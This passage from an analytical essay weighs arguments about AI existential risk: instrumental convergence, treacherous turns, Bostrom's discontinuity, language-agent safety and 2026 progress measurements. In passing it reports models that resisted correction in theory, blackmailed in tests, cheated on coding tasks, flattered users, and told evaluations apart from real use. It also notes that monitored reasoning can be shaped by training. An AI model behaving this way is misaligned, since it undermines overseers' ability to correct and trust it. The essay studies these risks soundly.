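- *Leaving less to chance.* If an act has four equally likely results, its expected utility is the average of four random scores, and averages tend towards the middle. An act with one certain result is more often the best option, and also more often the worst. (Gallow proves this for scores that follow a bell curve with the same spread for every world.)
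- *Keeping her desires.* Suppose Sia can choose between a and b if she keeps her present desires, whereas new desires would make her choose a. Keeping them gives her the better of two outcomes, and changing them gives her a third. If all three scores come from the same distribution, she keeps her desires two times out of three.
- *Having more choices later.* Suppose someone offers Sia a different prize each day for ten days, and the game ends when she takes one. The first prize has only a one in ten chance of being her favourite, so she waits with a probability of 90 percent.

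Wanting more choices can lead an agent to risk its own survival. Gallow describes a game of Russian roulette in which Sia can stop and stay alive, or play and, if she survives, face the same decision again. Playing leads to more choices, so she is likely to play. Exterminating humanity might make the future more predictable, but trying would leave a lot to chance because the result would depend on how people fought back.

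The tendency to keep her desires is more worrying, because it could lead Sia to resist anyone who tried to correct her. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Both results can be right, since Sia may usually prefer to keep her desires even if rationality doesn't require it.

Gallow concludes that these tendencies support Bostrom's claim about catastrophe weakly at best. But real developers wouldn't build an AI with desires like Sia's. Her scores for different worlds are independent, so if she gives a high score to a world with a million paperclips, she is no more likely to give one to a world with a million and one. Companies want AI that produces more of something, such as sales or working software, and extra resources usually help with that. An AI with such goals has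 more reason to seek power than Sia does.

This defence of the convergence thesis relies on a premise about which goals training produces, and those goals depend on the development path. Gallow assumes random desires only for the sake of argument, and suggests that an AI trained to do a task is more likely to want to do that task than to want any of the countless alternatives. Cappelen and colleagues accept that researchers are still investigating exactly how strong convergence arguments are.

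### An argument from human power alone

Alex Flint tried to avoid assumptions about an AI's goals altogether. *AI Risk for Epistemic Minimalists* (2021) argues from what happens when people gain power, and goes roughly like this:

1. Every system that now has power over the planet's future needs people as parts.
2. AI may soon make it possible to build powerful systems that don't.
3. People are good at improving things they can tinker with, so they will improve these systems over years or decades.
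4. People will therefore gain power quickly, at least for a time.
5. In the past, gains in human power have raised existential risk, so by default we should expect this one to raise it too.

A court illustrates the first step, because nobody would deliver a summons if its judges and clerks disappeared. Google's search engine can answer a query without human help, but it would soon fail without the people who maintain its software and power supply. The Mars rover Curiosity can do a few things alone, but it affects the future only through people who use its data. The third step relies on the fact that nobody has been able to improve human minds by trial and error, the way engineers have improved aeroplanes and phones. Once a powerful system has no human parts, people can improve all of it that way.

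Flint intends the argument to cover AI agents, the gradual automation of factories and governments, and emulated human minds. The argument doesn't depend on whether progress is fast or slow, or on how long people keep control of their new power, which could be minutes or forever. Flint compares humanity to a teenager who suddenly gains vast wealth and the ability to remake the physical world. The teenager might do well if the power came slowly, in step with growing wisdom, but would probably do badly if it came all at once.

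This argument is more general than Bostrom's, but it still rules out some futures, such as a technical plateau that leaves every powerful system dependent on people. Its weakest step is the appeal to history. Existential risk is probably higher now than ten thousand years ago, as Flint says, but much of the rise came from a few recent inventions, above all nuclear weapons. Farming, printing and antibiotics also gave people power, without any obvious threat of extinction, so the record is mixed if we treat each invention as a separate case. Flint accepts that some gains in power have lowered the risk, and claims only that the overall trend is upward.

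The argument also gives no estimate of how much the risk would rise. Its conclusion would be true whether the risk rose from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 or to 50 percent.

Flint adds a reason to think that nobody is managing the risk well. Companies seemed to be releasing machine-learning systems as fast as ordinary economic incentives dictated. That might happen to be the wisest pace, but if countries were producing nuclear weapons at the pace the market set, few people would believe that anyone had chosen it for safety. A slower pace wouldn't prove good management either, since it could result from haphazard regulation. The market-driven pace is decent evidence of poor coordination in 2021, but it doesn't show which pace would be safe.

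### Easy calls and hard calls

Yudkowsky and Soares defend a far stronger conclusion in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that an outcome can be an "easy call" even when the route to it is a hard one, and they don't claim to know how or when a superintelligence would kill everyone. Lincoln Quirk's review, *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, quotes their main examples. We can be nearly certain that your lottery ticket won't win without knowing which numbers will be drawn, and we can predict that an ice cube will melt in a glass of hot water without knowing where each molecule will go.

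If human extinction were an easy call in this sense, uncertainty about the path would hardly matter. So we need to know what makes the ice cube so predictable and whether anything similar applies to AI.

Ice melts in hot water because the same molecules and energy can form vastly more arrangements as lukewarm water than as ice surrounded by hot water. Collisions keep shuffling the molecules, so they almost always end up in one of the lukewarm arrangements. Physicists can calculate how many more of these there are. They also know the conditions under which the prediction holds, since the same cube would stay frozen in a freezer. The lottery forecast similarly relies on knowing the odds and that the draw is fair.

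In the AI case, the arrangements correspond to the goals an AI could end up with. Suppose that hardly any of these goals would leave room for people if a superintelligence pursued them. The orthogonality thesis supports the idea that the range of possible goals is enormous. But the argument also needs an equivalent of the shuffling, a reason to think that training picks from this range largely independently of what developers want. Developers choose the training data, look at the results and train again. They may fail to get the goals they want, but their failures needn't resemble random draws. Counting arguments about trained models are meant to supply the missing reason.

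Yudkowsky and Soares draw an analogy to evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who ate calorie-rich food, and their descendants came to love ice cream, which nobody could have predicted from the ancestral diet. In the same way, they argue, an AI that gains new options may pursue things its developers never foresaw.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reject this analogy. They founded Mechanize, a company that aims to make it possible to automate all valuable work, so they have a stake in the debate. They point out that evolution acts only on genes, which contain nothing that an animal learns during its life. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains today's models, adjusts every number in the network directly. They compare gradient descent to the way a child learns, since a child who grows up where everyone condemns lending at interest will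 very probably condemn it too.

A reader writing as S.K. replied that people also grow up in cultures that condemn extramarital sex, and some have it anyway. The example shows that upbringing controls behaviour imperfectly, which is enough to worry about in a superintelligence, but not that the result is unpredictable, which the ice cream analogy requires.

The dispute is about AI trained by gradient descent. A brain emulation would get its motives from the brain it copies, so conclusions about gradient descent wouldn't settle whether those motives were safe. The easy call therefore assumes a particular development path.

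Another of the book's examples, the chess program Stockfish, is more helpful. Stockfish will beat you even though you can't predict its moves. This supports the claim that a superintelligence could defeat humanity if it tried, but not that it would try, since Stockfish plays to win because its programmers designed it to. Quirk accepts that AI will far exceed human intelligence and could defeat us, but is less persuaded that it would choose to, or that it wouldn't serve its creators. Quirk adds that people shouldn't build superintelligence whether the probability of disaster is 10, 50 or 90 percent. That may well be true, but it is an argument for caution under uncertainty, which doesn't require disaster to be easy to predict.

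### Can anyone test such claims?

Barnett and colleagues object more broadly that no observation seems to count against the theory. They ask for a theory that also makes predictions about weaker systems, so that it could turn out to be wrong, and they don't require an example of a hostile superintelligence. Millions of people use AI every day, often in situations that its training data didn't include, and they rarely catch it plotting against anyone.

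Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a model will sound friendly if its developers trained it to, so its words are weak evidence of its goals. Barnett and colleagues think this reasoning could make anybody look suspicious, even a coworker who brings cookies to the office. The coworker might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence.

The book's online appendix lists evidence, including models that resorted to blackmail in tests, cheated on coding tasks or flattered users excessively. Yudkowsky and Soares see signs of "alien" drives in this behaviour, while Barnett and colleagues object that all of it is recognisably human. S.K. points to a stranger case, the fascination with spirals that appeared in GPT-4o and some Claude models. S.K. adds that human-like drives would be bad enough, given what ordinary people did under the Nazis. One commenter on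 *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* rightly called the last point a different argument. An AI might be dangerous because it resembles us or because it doesn't, but evidence for one of these claims doesn't support the other.

S.K.'s best reply concerns the lack of plots. No AI at the time could survive without people or take over the world, so an AI that wanted to do so would have gained nothing by trying. We would expect to see few attempts whether or not the theory was true. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50 percent chance that very capable AI would turn on people. The reader expects today's weaker AI to behave well with a probability of 90 percent if that is true and 99 percent if it is false. After observing good behaviour, the reader's estimate should be

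(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.99) ≈ 48%.

The estimate hardly changes. Barnett and colleagues are right that good behaviour today is a poor test of the theory, but this also means that such behaviour can't do much to refute it. They also say that the theory "would most naturally predict" plots we could already catch. If so, the theory is testable and has failed a test. Their position is most consistent if they mean that an early version of the theory made a prediction that failed, and that its defenders then adopted a version that makes no predictions.

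A claim that nobody can test yet may still be true, but the lack of tests weakens the case for near certainty. A person who is confident that AI will be safe faces a similar problem. With the ice cube, we can compare the temperature in the glass with the theory's prediction at every minute, and people have watched countless ice cubes melt. For the AI forecast, we have no earlier cases and can take few measurements along the way. An endpoint may be easier to predict than a route, but confidence in the endpoint still needs a basis.

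Barnett and colleagues also argue that developers can make AI safe by releasing it, finding faults and fixing them, as engineers did with cars and aeroplanes. As evidence, they say models became much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5. Yudkowsky and Soares think this method will fail at the crucial moment, because developers can test their ideas only on AI that is too weak to kill everyone, and the ideas must then work the first time on AI that is strong enough. They argue that slow progress wouldn't help, comparing AI to dragons that would roast their captors once fully grown, however slowly they matured.

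Barnett and colleagues deny that there is such a sharp line between before and after. They point to Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which can't take over the world either. They expect AI systems to pass through a similar stage, when they are strong enough to cause trouble but too weak to take over. S.K. answers with AI 2027, in which developers improve one model after another and still miss the misalignment of a model whose reasoning they can't read. That scenario is fiction, so it can't show that such a failure is likely, but it does show that the optimistic claim assumes a particular path, in which developers can see the faults at the intermediate stage and survive them.

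### When agreement between paths is evidence

Someone who accepts all this might still be impressed that people have found a danger on every path they have examined. Philosophers of science have studied this kind of reasoning, which they call *robustness analysis*.

In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966), the biologist Richard Levins proposed building several models with different simplifications and trusting the results on which they agree. He advised this because every workable model of nature leaves things out or distorts them. As he put it, "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". His example used three models of how species adapt to their surroundings. The models made different simplifications, but all implied that an uncertain environment favours species that can live in a broad range of conditions.

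Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober criticised the method in 1993. If we know that at least one of the models is true, then a result that follows from all of them must be true. But if we know that all the models are false, it is unclear why their agreement would be evidence about nature. If we don't know either way, the shared result may come from an assumption the models share. Levins replied that comparing models is useful because it separates results that depend on a common core from results that depend on the simplifications. We then need observation to find out whether the core is true.

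Several arguments together provide weaker evidence if they share a doubtful assumption. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20 percent chance that advanced AI would be very dangerous, then hears three arguments that it would be, each about a different path, and all three seem sound. Each argument had an 80 percent chance of seeming sound if AI is dangerous and a 40 percent chance if it isn't, so one such argument doubles the odds of danger. If the arguments fail independently, the odds rise from 1:4 to 8:4, a probability of 67 percent. If they all depend on the same doubtful step, so that either all seem sound or none does, the odds double only once, to 2:4, or 33 percent.

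The usual arguments start from different problems but share their later steps. On the language-model path, training may produce goals that developers didn't intend. On the brain-like path, developers may design the wrong reward signal. In a patchwork, the whole system may have goals that nobody chose. Each argument then claims that a system with the wrong goals will seek power and that people will fail to stop it. Agreement between the paths shows that the conclusion doesn't depend on the kind of AI, but it doesn't support the step about seeking power, which Gallow questions. That step is part of what Levins calls the common core.

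Flint's argument doesn't need this step. It depends on doubtful history instead of doubtful claims about what an AI would want, so it adds more support to Bostrom's conclusion than another argument about misaligned goals would. Both arguments still assume that AI will become very powerful. Together they give reasonable support to the claim that such AI would add to existential risk, but further premises are needed to conclude that it would kill everyone.

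Reassuring arguments can have the same flaw. Cars, aeroplanes and electricity all became safer through trial and error, but in each case accidents left plenty of people alive to correct the fault. If an AI accident might not, then examples like these aren't strong evidence that AI will become safer in the same way, however many there are or however much the technologies differ.

### The price of generality

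A general argument avoids many ways of being wrong, but it often gives people little idea of what to do, as Flint concedes. *AI Risk for Epistemic Minimalists* addresses whether anything can be done about the danger only by noting that there are many possible courses of action, and that it would take a very strong argument to show that none of them works.

In the discussion under *General vs specific arguments for the longtermist importance of shaping AI development*, the commenter who compared AI to climate change preferred specific arguments for guiding action, but allowed that general ones can prompt people to look for specific ones. For example, someone who knows that the Earth is warming but has never heard of the greenhouse effect has a reason to find out why it is warming. Clarke replied that it makes sense to separate "why should I care?" from "if I do care, what should I do?", and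 to answer the first with the strongest general argument. People who hear a detailed scenario too early may dismiss the whole subject because they dislike the scenario.

This works only if both answers concern the same danger, which they didn't when Alice persuaded Bob. Clarke also thought general arguments support a wider range of projects than an argument about a single threat does.

Another commenter doubted that anyone could yet make a highly specific argument with much confidence. Even Christiano's *What failure looks like*, which Clarke gave as an example of such an argument, describes two scenarios and leaves out many details. Few people have worked out such scenarios in detail, and those who have disagree, so it is hard to decide which problem is most urgent.

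Yudkowsky and Soares use their general argument to propose an international agreement to stop advancing AI everywhere. The argument can support a complete halt without identifying which kind of AI is dangerous, but any weaker policy requires that knowledge. For example, a government that wants to test AI before release has to decide which systems to test and what to look for, and the answers would be different for a language model, a brain-like AI and a network of trading agents.

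## What becomes of an argument when AI takes a path it did not assume?

When AI develops differently from how an argument assumed, the argument no longer supports its conclusion, but the conclusion may still be true for other reasons. People who believe the conclusion usually look for those reasons, and readers then have to decide whether the new reasons repair the argument or are only an excuse for keeping it.

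Nick Bostrom's alarming argument in *Superintelligence* (2014) assumes that AI will improve very suddenly, while Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's reassuring 2023 argument assumes that AI agents will keep their goals and plans in plain English. AI has not followed either path closely so far, so the two arguments are a good test of whether a reader treats alarming and reassuring arguments alike.

### Where Bostrom's argument needs a sudden jump

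In *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, Adamczewski (2019) finds that Bostrom treats misaligned goals as the source of the danger, assumes a discontinuity, and concludes that an existential catastrophe is likely. Several steps toward that conclusion depend on the discontinuity.

One claim in some AI risk arguments is that a single AI gains a "decisive strategic advantage", enough power to dominate the world. It has to be far ahead of every other AI, as well as of people, to do that. If progress is gradual and rivals are close behind, the second-best system is nearly as strong as the best.

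Bostrom also argues that people can't solve the problem by trial and error. As with Ngo's argument about the first mistake, that wouldn't follow if developers could learn from weaker systems.

In a "treacherous turn", a misaligned AI behaves well until it is strong enough to win. This would surprise people only if no earlier system had been caught trying to deceive them. If progress is gradual, less capable systems would try to hide their goals and fail. Bostrom compared humanity to small children playing with a bomb, but with gradual progress the first failures would be much less destructive than that comparison implies.

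Some of the book's defenders deny that it relies on a discontinuity, and say it claims only that progress will be extremely fast once AI matches people. Bostrom did discuss a "moderate" takeoff lasting months or years, as well as a fast one lasting minutes to days. The defenders have a point, because the argument's steps require only fast progress, and how fast depends on the step. To gain a decisive advantage, an AI has to improve faster than its rivals can catch up. To rule out trial and error, it has to become dangerous before developers can find and correct a fault. A discontinuity is the simplest way to meet both conditions, but fast enough continuous progress would also meet them.

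### Garfinkel's criticisms

Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, believed that work on AI was among the best ways to improve the long-term future. But he thought people had accepted the classic arguments too easily, with too little scrutiny given the millions of dollars and many careers that rested on them. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* summarises his position. He had already raised doubts in a talk, EA Global's *How sure are we about this AI stuff* (2018).

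Garfinkel accepts the orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses as Bostrom states them, but thinks it was a mistake to present them as nearly enough to establish a high risk.

The claim about speed has a different problem, which is that it may be false. In a well-known debate, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson both expected growth to become much faster. They disagreed about how sudden and extreme the change would be, and whether it would happen in one place or across the whole economy. The classic argument works only if the change is sudden, extreme and local.

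Garfinkel still finds some merit in the underlying intuition, which doesn't require a jump. If AI systems are more powerful than people and have different goals, people won't be able to stop them, and it may be hard to rule out small but important differences in goals. But Garfinkel wasn't sure that anyone could turn this intuition into a rigorous argument, and warned that if the field took years to notice the flaws in its old arguments, it may be no better at judging the new ones.

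### The gradual versions

Paul Christiano and the AI risk researcher Katja Grace dropped the assumption of a discontinuity but kept the worry about misaligned goals. As Adamczewski summarises their view, if advanced AI spreads through the economy before anyone has solved the alignment problem, human values will eventually lose their influence over the future. This argument depends on the gap between AI and people. Even if a hundred companies had equally good AI, people could still lose control to all those systems together.

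Christiano's version starts from the fact that AI is easier to train on goals we can measure. A police force that rewards its AI for lowering the number of reported crimes may get a system that discourages people from reporting them. As AI runs more of the world, measurable goals displace the things people cared about, and it becomes harder for anyone to notice or object.

An obvious reply is that people would correct the misalignment early, while the systems were still weak. One commenter on Adamczewski's summary objected that people may see a fault without knowing how to fix it, and that a system with the wrong goals may be "aligned enough" to be useful, so people would keep using it. The commenter still expected humanity to cope, but mostly out of a general faith in people.

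Another commenter imagined decades of worsening accidents. After each one, countries argue about what to do, and some ban the research while others speed it up, hoping that smarter systems will help with alignment. Eventually there is an accident that nobody can undo. The commenter was confident that a 200-year transition would be slow enough to prevent this, but was less confident about faster ones.

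Adamczewski also lists dangers that involve no alignment failure, such as misuse, war between great powers, and competition that erodes people's values. These don't depend on a discontinuity either, though Adamczewski thinks they would rarely be existential in scale.

### Repair or rationalisation?

This history looks suspicious to a sceptic. If the old argument was sound, its defenders should have refined it. Instead, they replaced a central premise and kept worrying about the same thing, as people do when they have settled on a conclusion in advance.

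Defenders answer that new fields often begin with a rough picture and fill in the details later. Garfinkel compares this to a mathematical proof with a gap, where it can be reasonable to think the idea is right and that somebody will fill the gap or find another assumption that works. The comparison favors the defenders, because mathematicians can check a repaired proof line by line and nobody can do that with an argument about future AI.

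A third commenter on Adamczewski's summary had the impression that many people who found the discontinuity argument persuasive thought a discontinuity was less likely than not, but likely enough to prepare for. Evidence of gradual progress should lower their estimates of that likelihood without overturning their reasoning.

For everyone else, a new premise is a repair if it passes three checks:

1. Someone who rejects the conclusion could still accept the evidence for the new premise.
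2. The conclusion changes along with the premise. A different mechanism should come with a different probability, different warning signs or a different remedy.
3. The new version makes a prediction that could turn out to be wrong.

The last check is based on the work of the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos, who called a research programme "degenerating" if its defenders kept adjusting it to explain away failures and never predicted anything new.

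The gradual versions do fairly well. Even someone who thinks AI is harmless can agree that companies buy systems that score well on measurable targets. Getting the first superintelligence right is no longer enough if the problem is competition among many ordinary systems. The conclusion is also weaker, and Adamczewski reports that Christiano and Grace seem undecided about whether the harm would count as an existential catastrophe. If their argument is right, people will keep using AI with visible faults. Models that flatter their users and cheat on coding tasks fit that prediction, but these faults are minor and far less serious than losing control of the future.

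We can put numbers on the second check. Suppose a reader gives a discontinuity a 50 percent chance, and thinks the risk of catastrophe is 40 percent with one and 5 percent without. The overall risk is

0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 5% = 22.5%.

Years of gradual progress then persuade the reader that a discontinuity has only a 10 percent chance, and the overall risk falls to

0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 5% = 8.5%.

Next, the reader hears Christiano's argument and raises their estimate of the risk without a discontinuity from 5 to 15 percent, which brings the overall risk back up to 17.5 percent. To return to exactly 22.5 percent, they would have to raise that estimate to almost 21 percent instead. That could be right, but it would be quite a coincidence. Someone whose overall estimate stays the same through all of these changes is probably working backwards from the answer.

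The weight a new argument deserves also depends on how hard people searched for it. Suppose clever defenders of a conclusion would find a plausible new argument 90 percent of the time if the conclusion were true and 60 percent of the time if it were false. Then finding one multiplies the odds that the conclusion is true by only 1.5.

### How sudden has progress been?

In November 2026, OpenAI released unusually direct evidence about its own progress. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports measurements of how well the company's base models predict text. A base model has finished pretraining, the text-prediction stage, but hasn't yet gone through reinforcement learning. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better.

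In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the logarithm of perplexity for 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5. All the models were measured on the same sample of OpenAI's code. The logarithm fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity itself went from falling about 2 percent a year to about 14 percent.

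On a graph, this is a bend in a continuous line, and there are reasons not to read too much into it. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, the speed-up could be about four to ten times, depending on how METR fits the trend. The bend is less obvious in Anthropic's curve. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) mentions that the text sample was small and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement.

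The commenter gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a more ordinary explanation for the fast pace. gw points out that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining, then solved the problem and applied two years of research at once. On this account the company was catching up, and the pace needn't last.

Perplexity also leaves out much of what makes a model capable. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that perplexity doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss (the logarithm of perplexity), but Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives their capability scores as 127 and 149 and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. OpenAI's base models hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the finished products improved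 a great deal.

Broad measures of ability show a different bend, in 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its capabilities index began to grow almost twice as fast in April of that year, around the time companies turned to reinforcement learning and to models that reason at length before answering. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, however, one of the four measures, based on a coding test that allows five attempts and no outside tools, grew at a steady rate throughout. Techkoll reports that neither Epoch's index nor a similar one from METR shows a second bend in early 2026 to match the one in perplexity.

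The blogger nostalgebraist breaks Epoch's index down by company in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's rate of improvement doubled in 2024, and the company overtook its rivals. Anthropic's rate did not change then, but it rose by a similar factor in late 2025, and Anthropic took the lead. Each company sped up once, and neither gained a lasting advantage from it.

This is fairly good evidence that AI has not made the kind of jump Bostrom's argument depends on. But faster progress makes two of the argument's steps more likely to hold even without a jump. When ability grows twice as fast, a two-month lead equals four months of progress at the old pace. Developers also have less time for trial and error. Suppose that, at the old pace, AI would take four years to get from causing trouble to being able to take over, and that developers need a year to correct a serious fault. At twice the pace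 they would have two years, which is still enough, but at seven times the pace they would have only about seven months, which is too short.

### Agents with plans in plain English

A *language agent*, in Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's sense, is a program built around a language model. The program stores its goals, beliefs and plans as ordinary sentences, and repeatedly calls the model to update them and decide what to do next.

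Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town whose residents were all language agents. Each began with a written backstory and kept a file of what it saw. It used a language model to pick out the important memories and draw general lessons from them, and it wrote a plan for each day. One resident, Sam Moore, woke up with the goal of running in a local election, and by the end of the day the whole town was discussing his chances.

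Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that this design avoids the main problems of training AI by reward. In one experiment, researchers wanted a system to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside, but it learned to flip the red brick over instead. In another, researchers trained an AI to open chests with keys in a setting where keys were scarce. When they moved it to a setting with plenty of keys and few chests, it collected keys for their own sake.

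You can tell a language agent to put the red brick on top of the blue one, and its model has enough information about the world to infer that flipping the red brick over doesn't count. It can also infer that spare keys are useless once the chests are open. If the agent planned something dangerous, people could read the plan in the file where the agent records it.

### From 10 percent to 0.05 percent

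To turn this into a probability, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini assume AGI arrives and use the last four of Carlsmith's premises. They then lower the probabilities, by a lot in one case and by less in another.

| Premise, supposing the ones above it are true | Carlsmith | Large reduction | Modest reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe AI is much harder to build than dangerous AI | 40% | 4% | 20% |
| Some systems seek power | 65% | 32.5% | 49% |
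| Humanity permanently loses control | 40% | 4% | 20% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| All four | 9.9% | 0.05% | 1.9% |

The large reduction divides the probabilities of two premises by ten and another by two, making the overall probability 200 times smaller. The modest reduction makes it about five times smaller. In their introduction, they suggest cutting the risk by roughly a factor of ten.

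Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini write that these probabilities reflect both "how safe language agents are" and how likely people are to deploy them. They therefore combine P(D|path) with P(path), and we have to separate the two to see what the argument claims.

Let q be the probability that AGI consists of language agents. Then the risk of a misalignment catastrophe is

q × P(D|language agents) + (1 − q) × P(D|other AI).

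Suppose other kinds of AI carry Carlsmith's risk of about 10 percent. Even if language agents were perfectly safe, q would have to be at least 99.5 percent to bring the total risk down to 0.05 percent, and at least 81 percent to bring it down to 1.9 percent. If language agents carried a 1 percent risk, q would have to be at least 90 percent to bring the total down to 1.9 percent.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini give reasons to expect a high q. They think language agents are more capable and easier to use than rival designs, that people prefer systems they can understand, and that the safety benefits will attract investment. Those reasons could support 80 or 90 percent, but not 99.5 percent, given that nobody had built an AGI of any kind and the design was only months old.

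Merging the two questions also causes trouble when the premises are multiplied together. Suppose q is 90 percent, that safe language agents are easy to build, and that Carlsmith's numbers hold for other AI. The premise that safe AI is much harder to build then has a probability of 0.1 × 40% = 4%, the same as in the "large reduction" column. However, if that premise is true, the AI can't consist of language agents, so the remaining premises should keep Carlsmith's original values. The total is

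0.04 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 ≈ 1%,

about twenty times the published figure. Lowering the later premises as well counts the same good news again. It would be legitimate only to the extent that language agents were easy to catch even in a world where they were hard to make safe.

In *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, Kirk-Giannini later set out the comparison more carefully, arguing that we should judge a safety strategy by comparing the probability of a safe outcome if people adopt it with the probability if research carries on as usual. The paper replies to the philosopher Inchul Yum, who had argued that agents that are easier to align are also easier for criminals to use. Kirk-Giannini accepts that this danger is real and notes that the original argument set it aside. So even if the 0.05 percent estimate were right, it would cover only loss of control, and the risk from misuse would add to it.

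### When reinforcement learning reached the language model

The argument depends on the language model inside the agent. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini imagine an advanced model, GPT-10, that develops its own goals. If someone asks the agent to organise a Valentine's Day party, the model might write a plan that secretly serves those goals. A language model could acquire such goals if developers trained it to act as an agent itself, rewarding it for completing tasks, instead of treating it as a component.

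They reply that the model would be in no position to scheme. Nobody tells it that its answers control an agent, and it has no information about how the agent works. Using the agent doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so to pursue a plan over several days it would have to leave itself notes in the agent's memory, where anyone could read them.

That was a reasonable description of the agents in Smallville. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also foresaw that if language agents did worse than systems trained by reinforcement learning, companies would have a reason to invest in reinforcement learning instead. They suggested limiting reinforcement learning to separate modules for narrow tasks, and thought the safest course might be to keep a model like GPT-4 at the core and give it a longer memory and better tools.

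Instead, from 2024, companies applied more and more reinforcement learning to the language model itself, which is probably a large part of why ability grew faster. Today's agents still run on language models and write out plans in English, so the forecast about what people would build was largely correct. But companies changed the detail that made those agents safe. A developer who rewards a model for passing tests faces the same problem as the researchers with the Lego brick, and some models have learned to cheat on the tests.

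Models can also recognize more about their situation than the reply allows. A November 2026 experiment in METR's *Notes* found that recent models are increasingly able to distinguish tests of alignment from tests of ability, often because something about the setting looks fake. Such a model can probably also tell when it is running an agent. Reading these systems' written reasoning for signs of what they are planning often helps monitors catch bad behaviour, but that reasoning isn't a complete record of what drives the systems, and training can teach them to control it.

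A defender could try to repair the argument by relying on monitoring alone. The new claim would be that people can check the agents' reasoning and stop the dangerous ones, perhaps using a weaker model to grade each plan, as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini proposed. This passes the three checks, since even a pessimist can accept experiments on monitoring, and those experiments could come out badly. It also leads to a more modest conclusion. Monitoring does nothing to make safe AI easier to build, so only the premise about losing control should fall. If monitoring halves that premise, the total is

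0.4 × 0.65 × 0.2 × 0.95 ≈ 4.9%,

and if it divides it by ten, the total is about 1 percent. Anyone who still quotes 0.05 percent is making the same mistake as the worried reader whose estimate never moves.

### Sorting the outcomes

An argument is refuted if it is wrong about the path it assumed. If AI takes another path, the argument no longer applies, though it may have been right about the path it assumed. An argument is repaired if it has a new premise that passes the checks, and it is still pending if AI could yet take the assumed path. Different parts of the same argument can fall into different categories.

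| Claim | Outcome so far | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonality and convergence nearly suffice to show that catastrophe is likely | Refuted | The conclusion needs further premises on any path |
| Developers can't learn from weaker AI | No longer applicable | They have already found and corrected faults in many generations of models |
| The first sign of misalignment will be a successful takeover | No longer applicable | Weak models have already behaved badly in tests |
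| One AI will pull far ahead of the rest | Still waiting | The leading companies are close, but a short lead is worth more when progress is fast |
| Misaligned AI could take control of the future | Repaired, with a weaker conclusion | Christiano and Grace don't need a discontinuity |
| Language agents cut the risk to 0.05 percent | Refuted | The figure requires near certainty about what people will build |
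| A language agent pursues only the goals in its file | No longer applicable | Developers now train the model itself by reward |
| People can catch dangerous agents by reading their plans | Repaired, with a weaker conclusion | Monitoring helps but can fail |

The two refutations came from people checking the reasoning, not from anything that happened in AI development. Anyone could have done that checking on the day the arguments appeared. We can see from events that AI has left a path, but not what would have happened if it had stayed on it. The claims that no longer apply therefore keep whatever force they had, and would matter again if AI returned to the path. If companies gave up reinforcement learning and went back to agents like those in Smallville, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's case for their safety would matter as much as it did in 2023.

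It is more plausible that Bostrom's argument will apply again. Steven Byrnes expects a sudden jump if brain-like AI replaces language models, and language models might also produce very rapid progress by improving themselves. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) describes the feedback loop in which better AI does more of the research, which leads to better AI. If the loop is strong enough, progress will keep accelerating after AI has fully automated the research, even without more computing power, until AI reaches superintelligence.

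Davidson was responding to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that Anthropic's progress had become about 1.9 times as fast. Davidson takes this as strong evidence that full automation will come sooner, and as moderate evidence that an intelligence explosion will follow. The second inference is harder because it depends on each stage of the loop. Nostalgebraist's reading would weaken both inferences, since Anthropic's speed-up may only be the gain from reinforcement learning that OpenAI had already got in 2024.

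Suppose Davidson's case persuades the reader from the earlier example to raise the chance of a discontinuity, or of progress fast enough to have the same effect, from 10 to 25 percent. The overall risk goes up from 17.5 percent to

0.25 × 40% + 0.75 × 15% = 21.25%.

That is close to the 22.5 percent the reader started with, but more than half of it now comes from the gradual path, which originally contributed only 2.5 points.

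## Can today's language models serve as evidence about a different kind of AI?

The behaviour of today's language models is evidence about a different kind of AI only as far as the same causes produce behaviour in both. If the models are helpful because they learned from human writing, their helpfulness is weak evidence about a machine that learns without imitating anyone. But if the cause is that almost any learning system responds well to correction, other kinds of AI are likely to be helpful too.

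Steven Byrnes's argument about brain-like AI is a good test case because he accepts that language models mostly behave well, expects brain-like AI to behave terribly, and gives a reason for the difference.

### Byrnes's argument

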